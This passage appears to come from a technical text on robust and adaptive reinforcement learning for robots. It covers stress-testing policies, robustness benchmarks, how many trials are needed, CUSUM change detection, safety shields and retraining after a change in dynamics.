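For step 6, a tester with two or three uncertain parameters can try a grid of values. With ten values each, three parameters need 1,000 versions of the simulator and six need a million, so a tester with more than a few parameters has to use an optimiser or a trained adversary to search for weak points. A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. If failures occupy a thousandth of the range, 300 random draws have a 26 per cent chance of hitting one.

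### Recovery in adaptive policies

An adaptive policy can do harm during a test and still be performing well at the end. In the earlier example of a model-reference controller, the error grew from 0.1 to 1.0 before it died out, and an average over a long run would barely show this. The tester should therefore change a condition during the run and also measure the recovery time, from the change until performance is acceptable again, and the damage before recovery. This damage includes the return lost compared with a policy designed for the new condition, the largest error and any broken safety limits.

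The timing of a change can greatly affect how much reward a policy loses. Suppose the robot that judges from its slips whether a floor is slippery assumes that the floor never changes. If a grippy floor becomes slippery after 10 steps, the robot takes about 10 more steps on average to switch to careful walking. If the floor changes after 100 steps, the robot takes about 76 more, for the same reason as the courier who wrongly assumed that p was constant. Each fast step on the slippery floor earns 5 less than a careful one, so the loss rises from about 50 to about 380. A test that always changed the floor early would miss most of the loss that a later change can cause.

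Tests need to run long enough to catch failures that develop slowly. In the example with Rohrs's plant and a faulty sensor, the measured error fell for two hours before the loop became unstable, so a one-hour test would have missed the instability.

An adaptive policy must still be able to adapt after it is frozen for testing. If a controller adjusts its own gains, the tester fixes the update rule and the starting gains but lets the gains change. If the policy is a recurrent network, the tester fixes its weights but lets its memory update. The tester should clear the memory between runs only if it will also be cleared between runs in use.

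### RobustRLlib

Chen and colleagues' benchmark, published in October 2026, is the broadest test of robust methods so far. It compares 17 robust algorithms, two of which also limit a safety cost, with six standard ones. The online algorithms train in a simulator, and the offline ones train on fixed datasets of about a million transitions. For the standard control tasks, Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm five times, froze the resulting policies and ran each policy for 20 episodes per condition.

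They count 273 configurations, each a particular change to a particular task. The main comparison has 220, covering walking, manipulation, navigation and driving. Another 44 test different kinds of change separately on the one-legged Hopper, and the remaining 9 test combined changes. The total somewhat overstates the variety because some settings are counted twice, once online and once offline. These are 72 settings for three simulated walking and running robots in the main comparison, and the 22 settings in the separate Hopper tests.

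To compare tasks, they convert the average return R to a score,

S = 100 (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min).

For the Hopper, R_min is the return of a random policy, −20, and R_max is that of an expert, 3,234, so a return of 1,600 scores about 50. The scores are averaged first over the settings of each factor, then over the factors of each task, and finally over tasks.

The main comparison used 14 of the robust algorithms and all six standard ones. At the mildest of four levels of change, the robust methods scored 10.3 points more on average than the standard ones. At the most severe level, their lead was 5.1 points, and both groups performed much worse. For the three robots, gravity, body shape or motor strength changes by 10 per cent at the mildest level and by 40 per cent at the most severe. The domain randomisation policy for these robots had trained on changes of up to 10 per cent, so only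 the mildest level was within its training range.

Part of the robust methods' lead comes from the algorithms they build on. To separate out this effect, the next table also compares each method with its own base algorithm where the benchmark includes it. The intervals account for variation between training runs.

| Type of robust method | Lead over the standard group | Gain over its own base algorithm (95% interval) |
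| --- | --- | --- |
| Online, with a modified learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) |
| Online, with modified environments | 9.6 | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) |
| Offline, with a modified learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) |
| Offline, with modified data | 7.6 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) |
| Offline, with generated futures | 9.8 | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) |

Methods that learn from generated futures have the largest lead over the standard group, but most of it disappears when they are compared with their own base algorithm. The gains in the last column come from only one to three methods per row. In the first row, two of the three methods also trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for their base algorithm, PPO. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original study of those methods had it too.

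A method's stated purpose did not reliably predict its strengths. In the separate tests on the Hopper, domain randomisation with soft actor-critic did best under the changed dynamics it was designed for, but also when actions were delayed. ATLA-SA, which trains against an adversary that alters the policy's observations, did best both in the test with altered observations and in the one with altered actions. The offline methods showed no consistent pattern. A designer who needs a policy to handle delays, for example, would learn more from testing a method with delays than from reading its description.

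### Combined changes

Chen and colleagues then tested the strongest online method, ATLA-SA, and the strongest offline one, RORL, under several changes at once. RORL trains a policy to respond similarly to slightly different states. On the Hopper, they varied friction, mass and motor strength, pushed the robot, added noise to its motors and delayed its actions by one or two steps. In the other task, where a robot arm had to push an object to a goal, they varied the physics, sensor noise and timing, and moved the goal by 25 cm.

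Both methods fell below half their normal score in both tasks, and combining the changes lowered scores more than any single change did. Among single changes, those to the dynamics did the most damage. Delay was second for the Hopper, reducing its score by about two thirds, because a late correction can make a balancing robot fall. In the pushing task, moving the goal was second, reducing the score by about a quarter.

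These results do not show how much better another policy could have done. Some of the changes to the arm were extreme, with limbs between 3 per cent and 32 times their normal mass and joint damping up to 1,800 times normal. The scores compare each policy with good performance under normal conditions, so a low score could mean a weak policy or a nearly impossible task. Measuring regret would distinguish these cases, but would require training a policy for each changed condition.

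### Safety budgets and hardware

A policy can also complete its task while breaking a limit that its reward does not account for, such as a joint's range of motion. Safe reinforcement learning methods assign a cost to these violations and look for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget. Robust safe methods try to stay within the budget even when the dynamics change.

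As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, do this by extending domain randomisation. At each training step, the program applies the same action in several simulators with different physical parameters and compares the next states s′ they predict. The policy then trains with the cost

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ Σⱼ Var(s′ⱼ),

where c is the ordinary cost, Var(s′ⱼ) is the variance of the j-th component of the predictions, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The simulators might agree about a car that is standing still but disagree about one braking hard, because they assume different friction. The policy therefore learns to avoid hard braking where it could break a limit.

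The real machine will provably stay within the budget if the penalty is at least as large as the extra cost that simulator errors could add. The λ this requires depends on the gap between simulation and reality, which is unknown before the real machine runs. Simulators that all omit the same effect may give similar predictions and still be wrong.

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a model race car, with five trials per policy, and on a four-legged Unitree Go1, with ten. Ordinary domain randomisation kept to the budget in simulation but went far over it on both machines, while SPiDR stayed within it on both. On the Go1, SPiDR completed every trial without falling. RAMU, an earlier robust safe method, followed its commands in about 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, though it ran with its default settings, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap. The domain randomisation result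 is a good reason for step 7, because testing only in simulation would have missed the safety violations.

Chen and colleagues included both robust safe methods in a simulated test where a robot arm opens a drawer. The test used 14 conditions outside the training ranges, such as a heavier cabinet or more friction at the handle. Success meant opening the drawer more than 30 cm, and the budget limited how much the arm strained against the ends of its joints' ranges.

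| Method | Drawer opened | Episodes within the safety budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain randomisation with PPO | 99.6% | 0% |
| SPiDR with PPO | 99.6% | 84% |

A tester who measured only success would have rated these two policies equally, which shows the value of measuring safety separately. The domain randomisation policy scored 0 per cent, but its training included no safety cost, so it was not trained to protect the joints. With such a cost, domain randomisation might have produced a policy that respected the limit.

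Even SPiDR exceeded the budget in 16 per cent of episodes. A method that limits only the expected cost can allow this. For instance, if the cost is 15 in 84 per cent of episodes and 40 in the rest, the average is 19, which is within a budget of 20. If no single episode may exceed the budget, the designer needs a stricter requirement than a limit on the average.

### A policy that works from camera images

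Chen and colleagues also tested a vision-language-action policy, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained the existing model π₀.₅ further on demonstrations of a two-armed robot putting a battery into a computer mouse. They then changed eight conditions in simulation, one at a time.

The policy kept 95 per cent of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity, but 33 per cent under the strongest blur. The size of an image change was a poor guide to the harm it did. The blur altered the image by only 13 per cent, while a change in brightness altered it about seven times as much and had almost no effect on performance. Testers therefore need to rank image changes by their effect on the policy rather than by how much they alter the image.

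The test covered one policy on one task. The score measured how closely the robot's joints followed a recorded demonstration, so a policy could insert the battery and still lose points for moving differently. The researchers did take the delay and command noise from logs of the real robot, and they checked that their tests covered both milder and more severe values.

### What RobustRLlib leaves out

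The benchmark provides little evidence about adaptive policies. Of its robust methods, only ATLA-SA has a memory, which covers the last 100 steps. The benchmark does not include Rapid Motor Adaptation, RL², or any controller that adjusts its gains during use. Freezing the weights is a fair way to test a network with memory, but it prevents a method that learns by changing its weights from adapting.

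The scoring also suits fixed policies better than adaptive ones, because an average over an episode does not show how quickly a policy recovered or what happened before it did. Most conditions stay the same throughout an episode or vary only as random noise. Only three of the 22 Hopper settings follow a schedule: one gradually weakens the motors, one makes their strength rise and fall, and one pushes the robot at intervals. The benchmark's search for the most harmful observations also works only on networks without recurrent memory.

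The 10.3-point and 5.1-point leads come from 220 configurations, of which 212 change one physical quantity, such as gravity, friction or motor strength, and 8 distort the policy's actions. Only the smaller tests include delays and sensor noise. All the scores come from simulation, so the benchmark can help a designer choose which methods to try but can't replace a test of the finished policy on the machine it will control.

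### Two earlier benchmarks

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more tasks than RobustRLlib but compares fewer robust methods. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) focuses on changes in physics.

| | RRLS | Robust-Gymnasium | RobustRLlib |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 6 | Over 60 | 14 |
| Robust methods compared | 4 | 4 | 17 |
| Changes in delay | No | No | Yes |
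| Combined changes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

Gu and colleagues distinguish disturbances present in both training and testing from those that appear only in testing. When they added noise to a simulated HalfCheetah's observations or actions, the performance of standard algorithms fell faster if training had not included the noise. Testing with the same noise as in training shows whether a policy has learned to handle a known disturbance, but not how well it handles an unfamiliar one. Gu and colleagues also had a language model choose the errors in a four-legged robot's observations, and these errors did more harm than random ones of similar size.

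Zouitine and colleagues vary up to three physical parameters and test each policy on an evenly spaced grid of those parameters' values. Scores in the next table are scaled so that TD3, a standard algorithm, is 0 and M2TD3, which trains against an adversary that picks the physical parameters, is 1.

| Method | Worst case | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
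| RARL, with an adversary that applies forces | 0.33 | −0.30 |

M2TD3 did best in the worst case and domain randomisation did best on average, as their training objectives would suggest. RARL was better than the standard algorithm in the worst case but worse on average. A test report should therefore give both worst-case and average performance. The differences are uncertain, because results varied so much between training runs that Zouitine and colleagues could not draw statistical conclusions in many of the environments.

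### How many trials are enough

If a policy falls with probability p in each trial, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a fall is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300, this is 4.9 per cent when p = 0.01, and less for any larger p. A tester who sees no falls in 300 trials can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the fall rate is below about 1 per cent. For large n, the 95 per cent upper limit on the fall rate after n trials without a fall is roughly 3/n.

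| Trials without a fall | Upper limit on the fall rate, with 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

*Physical AI* gives a slightly lower minimum success rate for 20 successes in 20 trials, 83.2 per cent, because it uses a two-sided interval. If the policy falls once in 300 trials, the upper limit on its failure rate rises to about 1.6 per cent, and bringing it back to 1 per cent takes about 475 trials in total with no second fall. If the designer changes the policy to fix the fall, the count starts again from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different policy.

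The limit applies only to the conditions that the tester sampled. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) formally defines the success rate for a particular distribution of environments, and the trials must be independent draws from that distribution. The robot in the earlier example crosses a floor at full speed and falls only when the floor is wet, on one day in ten. If the tester runs all 300 trials on a dry day, the robot never falls, although its real fall rate is 10 per cent. If the tester spreads the trials over ten days, there is still a 35 per cent chance that all ten are dry, because the sample for this risk is ten days, not 300 crossings. Similarly, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) advises researchers who claim that a robot hand can handle unfamiliar objects to count the objects, not the attempts.

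Comparing two policies can take even more trials. *Physical AI* calculates that reliably distinguishing success rates of 60 and 70 per cent takes about 356 independent trials of each policy. *RoboLab* (2026) puts the uncertainty in a success rate near 50 per cent at about 30 percentage points either way after 10 trials, and recommends at least 100 trials per task for comparisons. Sequential tests, such as the one in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), can reduce the number of trials by checking results as they arrive and stopping once the evidence is clear.

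The purpose of the test also determines which trials to count. Chen and colleagues drew their 100 episodes per condition from five separately trained policies, which is appropriate for comparing training methods. A company that plans to release one policy needs to run all its trials on that policy.

At two minutes per trial, 300 trials on a real robot take ten hours for a single set of conditions, so most of the sweep has to happen in simulation. Running some of the same trials in simulation and on the robot shows how well the simulator predicts the real results. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that combining the two kinds of data can save up to a quarter of the hardware trials if the simulator predicts the real results closely. Combining them saves no trials if the two sets of results are unrelated.

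## Monitoring and retraining a policy after release

Floors, motors and payloads keep changing after a policy has passed its tests, so its operators need a way to notice a change and a plan for what the machine should do next.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

A monitor can use a dynamics model to predict the next state and record how much the real state differs from the prediction. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) predicts several steps ahead, averages the errors over all state variables, and also tracks errors in the predicted reward. It assumes that the policy is unreliable wherever the model predicts badly, because both learned from the same data.

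This assumption is reasonable but doesn't always hold. In the water-tank example, the controller with k = 0.3 works faster when the tank is half full, although the model then predicts only half the effect of each correction. The opposite can also happen, as with the thermometer that starts to read one degree too high. Only the first reading after the fault is a surprise, because later readings are all too high by the same amount and the changes between them still match the model. The monitor raises no alarm, and revealing the fault would require a second thermometer.

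One large error is weak evidence of a change, because noise produces large errors now and then. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the excess error over time. Let z be the latest error, measured in standard deviations above its normal average. The running sum S starts at 0, and at each step

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − 0.5).

The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, here 5. The 0.5, called the allowance, stops ordinary noise from building up in S. Taking the maximum with 0 prevents S from falling far below zero during a long quiet period, which would delay a later alarm.

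In this invented example, the average error rises by one standard deviation after step 4.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error z | 0.2 | 1.1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Sum S | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 5.4 |

The alarm comes at step 12, eight steps after the change. The largest single error is 2.3, and noise alone produces a larger one about once in 90 steps.

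### Choosing the threshold

Monitors often keep a second running sum for errors below the normal average. For this two-sided test, the statistics program JMP gives an average of 10.4 steps to detect a shift of one standard deviation and 465 steps between false alarms. A robot that acts 50 times a second would detect the shift in about a fifth of a second but would raise a false alarm about every nine seconds.

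A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. In the next table, a standard approximation supplies the figures that JMP does not.

| Threshold | Time between false alarms, at 50 steps a second | Steps to detect a shift of 1 standard deviation | Steps to detect a shift of 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 9 seconds | 10 | 140 |
| 8 | 3 minutes | 16 | 740 |
| 10 | 24 minutes | 20 | 2,100 |
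| 15 | 2.4 days | 30 | 26,000 |

Raising the threshold by 1 adds about two steps to the delay for the larger shift and cuts the false alarm rate by a factor of about 2.7. The added delay is worth accepting for large shifts but not for small ones. A shift of 0.25 is smaller than the allowance, so the sum reaches the threshold only when noise happens to push it there. A designer who wants to detect small shifts needs a smaller allowance, usually half the size of the shift.

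The time between false alarms also varies widely around these averages. For a threshold of 4.77, the statistics software company SigmaXL calculates an average of 370 steps between false alarms but a median of 255. These calculations assume independent, normally distributed errors with a known average and spread. A robot's consecutive errors are often related, for instance while one foot stays on a loose stone, so false alarms may be more frequent in practice.

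### Baselines that move

A model's normal prediction error may change while the model is still learning. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, addresses this by comparing each error with roughly the previous 100 readings. The agent is DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and practises inside it, and the monitor records the model's prediction error every 100 frames. In three simulated runs with an alarm threshold of 8, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames after gravity doubled, with no false alarms before the change.

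A moving baseline can also hide slow wear. Suppose the error rises by one standard deviation every 200 readings. The average of the last 100 readings lags the current error by about 50 readings, so the error stays only about 0.25 standard deviations above it. At a threshold of 8, the alarm goes off after about 740 readings on average, when the error has already risen by almost four standard deviations. A second test against a baseline fixed at release would catch this drift much sooner.

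Detection also depends on what the policy does. *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (2023) defines the best policy for detection as the one that leads to the earliest alarm. The robot in the earlier example slips on 10 per cent of steps on a grippy floor and 60 per cent on a slippery one. If the monitor is given these rates, it can add up the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at each step instead of z − 0.5. With a threshold of 5, it detects that the floor has become slippery after about 7 steps. If the robot walks so carefully that the rates are 1 and 2 per cent, detection takes about 1,300 steps. Monitoring therefore needs a policy that keeps acting in ways that reveal changes, a requirement known in adaptive control as persistent excitation.

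*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Liu, 2024) develops monitors for agents that have no dynamics model to compare with reality. These monitors check for changes in the distribution of states and actions or in the policy's behaviour.

### What to do after an alarm

The simplest response is to hand over to a backup controller. The four-legged robot that Tsuruhara and colleagues fitted with shoes has an emergency-stop button that puts the motors into a damping mode, which resists movement, without relying on the policy's software. An aircraft in flight needs a backup that can keep it flying. Either backup must be safe in the changed conditions. For the tank, k = 0.3 is a suitable backup for k = 0.8 because it is stable at all three water levels.

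The cost of the backup helps to determine the threshold. Suppose each alarm puts a robot into a slow mode for 10 seconds. With a threshold of 5, false alarms alone would keep it there about half the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for a threshold of 10. But waiting can be dangerous. If a change makes the loop unstable and the error grows by 20 per cent per step, the error is 6 times as large after 10 steps and 38 times as large after 20. (Growing errors also trigger the alarm sooner than the table suggests.)

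Another response is to switch to a different model, as some adaptive controllers do. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) presents a method that, according to Yang, runs a CUSUM test over several dynamics models and switches between contexts when it detects a change. For the tank, the designer could prepare models with b = 1, 2 and 3 and a suitable gain for each. A single correction is enough to tell them apart if there is little noise. Switching works well when a familiar condition returns, but a new kind of fault may not match any of the prepared models.

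### Filtering dangerous actions

A shield lets the policy keep acting but replaces actions that look dangerous. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, designed one that adjusts to hidden quantities such as friction and mass. It predicts the next state as a weighted sum,

ŝ′ = w₁g₁(s, a) + w₂g₂(s, a) + … + wₘgₘ(s, a).

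The functions g are neural networks trained in advance on 1,000 simulated episodes. During use, the program adjusts only the weights w, by least squares on recent transitions. The policy also receives these weights as a description of the current dynamics, much as in Rapid Motor Adaptation. For a robot that must keep away from obstacles, the shield works as follows:

1. If the robot is too far from every obstacle to reach one in a single step, carry out the policy's action.
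2. Otherwise, draw several candidate actions from the policy.
3. Predict the next state for each candidate.
4. Score each candidate by its predicted distance beyond the safety limit, minus 2Γ, where Γ is a bound on the prediction error.
5. Pick at random from the candidates with the highest positive scores. If no score is positive, take the candidate with the highest score.

The score subtracts the bound Γ twice because the predicted positions of the robot and the obstacle could both be wrong. If Γ is 5 cm, a candidate with a predicted clearance of 8 cm scores −2 and fails, while one with a predicted clearance of 15 cm scores 5 and passes.

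Γ is a bound on the next error, calculated from past errors by conformal prediction. With 100 past errors and an allowed failure rate of 2 per cent, Γ is the 99th smallest error. If the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the past errors, it is at most Γ with probability at least 98 per cent. A moving robot's errors do not meet this condition, because each state depends on the one before. Kwon and colleagues therefore use an adaptive version, which keeps adjusting Γ so that, over time, about 2 per cent of errors exceed it.

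Their theorem bounds the long-run fraction of steps that violate the safety limit by

δ + ε(1 − δ),

where δ is the rate at which errors exceed Γ and ε is the fraction of steps on which no safe action is available. With δ = 0.02 and ε = 0, the bound is 2 per cent, or 20 violations in 1,000 steps. If no safe action is available on 5 per cent of steps, it rises to 6.9 per cent. The theorem does not limit ε, and it assumes that δ is correct.

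The shield also has no conformal margin for the first 100 steps of each episode, while it collects errors to calculate Γ. The robot therefore has the least protection when the shield has the least data about the new dynamics. The hidden parameters stay fixed within an episode, so the analysis does not cover a payload that shifts halfway through.

Kwon and colleagues tested the shield in simulation with two kinds of robot on four tasks, such as reaching a goal without hitting obstacles. They combined it with a training method that discourages actions likely to lead to violations later. In training, physical parameters ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 times their normal values. The final test used values outside that range, from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5 times normal, and had more obstacles. Their plots of the final test show that the combination balanced return and safety better than six other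 safe reinforcement learning algorithms, even though those algorithms received the true hidden parameters.

Their detailed tables, which cover the training conditions, are less favourable. The tables compare the combined method with RCPO, the algorithm it builds on, for all eight pairs of robot and task.

| Candidate actions per step | Pairs with fewer violations than RCPO |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 6 of 8 |
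| 10 | 4 of 8 |
| 20 | 2 of 8 |
| 50 | 7 of 8 |

Much of this variation could be noise, since each setting had three training runs. Kwon and colleagues also note that large prediction errors can make the shield misjudge which actions are safe. The full check ran on 7 to 29 per cent of steps, and the method increased running time by 5 to 45 per cent.

### Which data to keep

Backups and shields limit the harm from a change, but regaining the lost performance may require retraining. The first decision is what to do with the old data. An agent that stores 150,000 transitions before the change and then collects 10,000 under the new dynamics has a dataset that is 94 per cent out of date.

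Yang compared three responses on a simulated two-legged walker. The first kept all the old data, the second kept only the latest 10,000 transitions, and the third kept the data but reset the dynamics model. The table gives the average return after the change.

| Change | Response | First 30,000 frames | Next 60,000 frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gravity doubled | Keep everything | 268 | 256 |
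| Gravity doubled | Discard old data | 323 | 459 |
| Gravity doubled | Reset the model | 171 | 441 |
| Motors at half strength | Keep everything | 172 | 173 |
| Motors at half strength | Discard old data | 278 | 467 |
| Motors at half strength | Reset the model | 183 | 440 |

Discarding old data gave the fastest recovery, while resetting the model caused a further drop in return before it caught up. The return was about 900 before the change, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that a walker at twice its original weight could recover.

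When gravity rose by only half, the result was the opposite. The agent that kept all its data recovered to about 900, while the one that discarded its old data levelled off at about 716, because much of the old experience was still useful. So an alarm alone is not enough reason to delete data. These comparisons began from a single trained agent and started each response at the known moment of the change. In a separate test with doubled gravity, the agent recovered just as well when the CUSUM alarm triggered the response.

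### Training a small addition to a frozen policy

Tsuruhara and colleagues freeze the original policy to preserve what it has learned. Their method, SHOES, adds two small modules with about 5,600 parameters in total, compared with about 190,000 in the original policy. The first module uses the robot's current observations to scale the policy's internal signals by a factor of 0.5 to 1.5 and shift them by at most 0.5. The second applies one fixed linear correction to the 12 joint commands. Neither module changes anything at the start, so the robot initially walks exactly as before.

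The modules then train for 30,000 steps, or 10 minutes of walking at 50 steps a second. The reward depends only on how well the robot follows its commanded speed and turning rate. The program keeps the robot within a 3-by-2-metre area by commanding it to walk towards random points inside that area.

In simulation, flat shoes cut the robot's speed in the commanded direction to 67 per cent of its barefoot level on average, and SHOES raised it to 93.5 per cent. The first module alone raised it to 78.7 per cent, while the second alone did not help. With four other kinds of footwear, including skates, the robot fell in 55 per cent of trials without adaptation and in 6 per cent with it. Retraining the whole policy for the same number of steps also worked. With these four kinds of footwear, the robot then reached 98 per cent of its barefoot speed, compared with 107 per cent with SHOES.

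On hardware, Tsuruhara and colleagues tested only one command, walking backwards at 0.30 metres per second, which had shown the largest loss in simulation.

| Real robot | Backward speed | Share of the command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shoes, original policy | 0.10 m/s | 33% |
| Barefoot, original policy | 0.15 m/s | 50% |
| Shoes, after SHOES training | 0.25 m/s | 83% |

The adapted robot was faster in shoes than the original had been barefoot, so the training seems to have corrected for the shoes and also for some of the gap between simulation and reality. The measurement doesn't show how the robot performed in other directions or at other speeds.

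### Retraining inside a learned model

Learning directly on a robot is difficult if the robot keeps falling over. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead use a short period of real data to correct a dynamics model, then retrain the policy inside that model. They tested the method on TRON 1, a two-legged robot that weighs about 19 kg.

1. In simulation, train a walking policy together with a neural network that predicts the next state from the last 16 steps.
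2. Run 20 different policies on the real robot in the new conditions, for about 30 minutes in total.
3. Train the network further on these recordings.
4. Retrain the walking policy inside the corrected network, with a penalty for states where several versions of the network's output layer disagree.

The first test added a 15 kg payload, and the second covered the floor with an oiled plastic sheet. The original policy failed all five trials in each condition. The retrained policies succeeded in four of five trials with the payload and all five on the oiled floor. Five successes in five trials give 95 per cent confidence only that the success rate on the oiled floor is above about 55 per cent.

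Dai and colleagues compared their method with stronger alternatives only in simulation. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Method | 15 kg payload | Slippery floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain randomisation, narrow ranges | 3% | 54% |
| Domain randomisation, wide ranges | 0% | 0% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 70% | 95% |
| Simulator with fitted mass and friction | 96% | 0% |
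| Retraining in the learned model | 97% | 99% |

The policy trained on wide ranges avoided falling by walking on its knees, which counted as failure. Fitting the simulator's parameters worked for the payload but not for the floor, where it estimated a friction of 0.89 instead of the true 0.25. Retraining in the learned model was the only method that did well in both tests, but it only slightly outperformed the best alternative in each.

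The final policy performed much better when the network trained on data from many policies. With the same total amount of simulated data, it scored 0.15 when the data came from one policy, 0.42 with 50 and 0.90 with 320 (higher is better). After training on data from a single policy, the network predicted that another policy would walk steadily, but that policy fell immediately in the simulator.

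A policy can also exploit small prediction errors that build up over time. On the slippery floor, a policy trained on two-second practice runs inside the network succeeded in 94 per cent of simulated trials, while one trained on 20-second runs succeeded in 13 per cent.

### Data from a failing machine

Both methods need data from the new conditions, where the released policy performs badly. Dai and colleagues needed half an hour of recordings for each condition and leave safer data collection to future work. SHOES training had no emergencies with flat shoes, but an operator would have to keep lifting the robot if its footwear made it fall often. A shield or backup controller can make data collection safer, but it keeps the robot out of some states the model needs data on.

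Retraining can also make a policy worse in its old conditions. SHOES avoids this because the designer can remove the modules when the shoes come off and keep a separate pair of modules for each kind of footwear. Someone still has to tell the robot what it is wearing, or the robot has to work it out. If a method overwrites the policy or deletes old data, the designer needs saved copies to restore them. Each retrained policy needs new tests before release.

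### How fast a policy can keep up

Theorists often describe a changing environment by its variation budget B, the total change in its rewards and transition probabilities over T steps. A rough calculation shows how B limits an agent that restarts learning every w steps.

The reward lost to learning is typically about √w per period, ignoring constants that depend on the size of the problem, so the total over T/w periods is T/√w. Reward is also lost because the data within a period go out of date. If the environment changes by v during a period, this loss is at most about v on each of its w steps. Over all periods it adds up to at most about Bw, where B is the total change in the environment. Longer periods reduce the loss from learning but increase the loss from old data. The two balance when w = (T/B)^(2/3), and the loss per step is then about (B/T)^(1/3).

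With T = 1,000,000 and B = 1, the agent should restart every 10,000 steps and will lose about 0.01 per step. If the environment changes 1,000 times as fast, the agent should restart every 100 steps and will lose about 0.1 per step. In general, no algorithm can improve on this rate for the worst pattern of changes that a given budget allows, although an environment with a few abrupt changes can be much easier.

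Even an agent that knows exactly what has changed may need a lot of computation to update its values. Peng and Papadimitriou proved in 2023 that after a change to a single action in a single state, the update can take time almost proportional to the number of states. Their proof assumes a widely accepted conjecture in complexity theory. They also found that updating is considerably easier when a new action is added than when an existing one changes.

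A policy does not need accurate values everywhere. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (2026) bounds the loss from planning with an estimated model by a weighted sum of the model's errors along the paths of the chosen policy and the best policy. For example, a courier can ignore the closure of a street they never use and have no reason to use. But if a faster street opens, it may be on the best route, and a monitor that checks predictions only along the old route will not detect the change.
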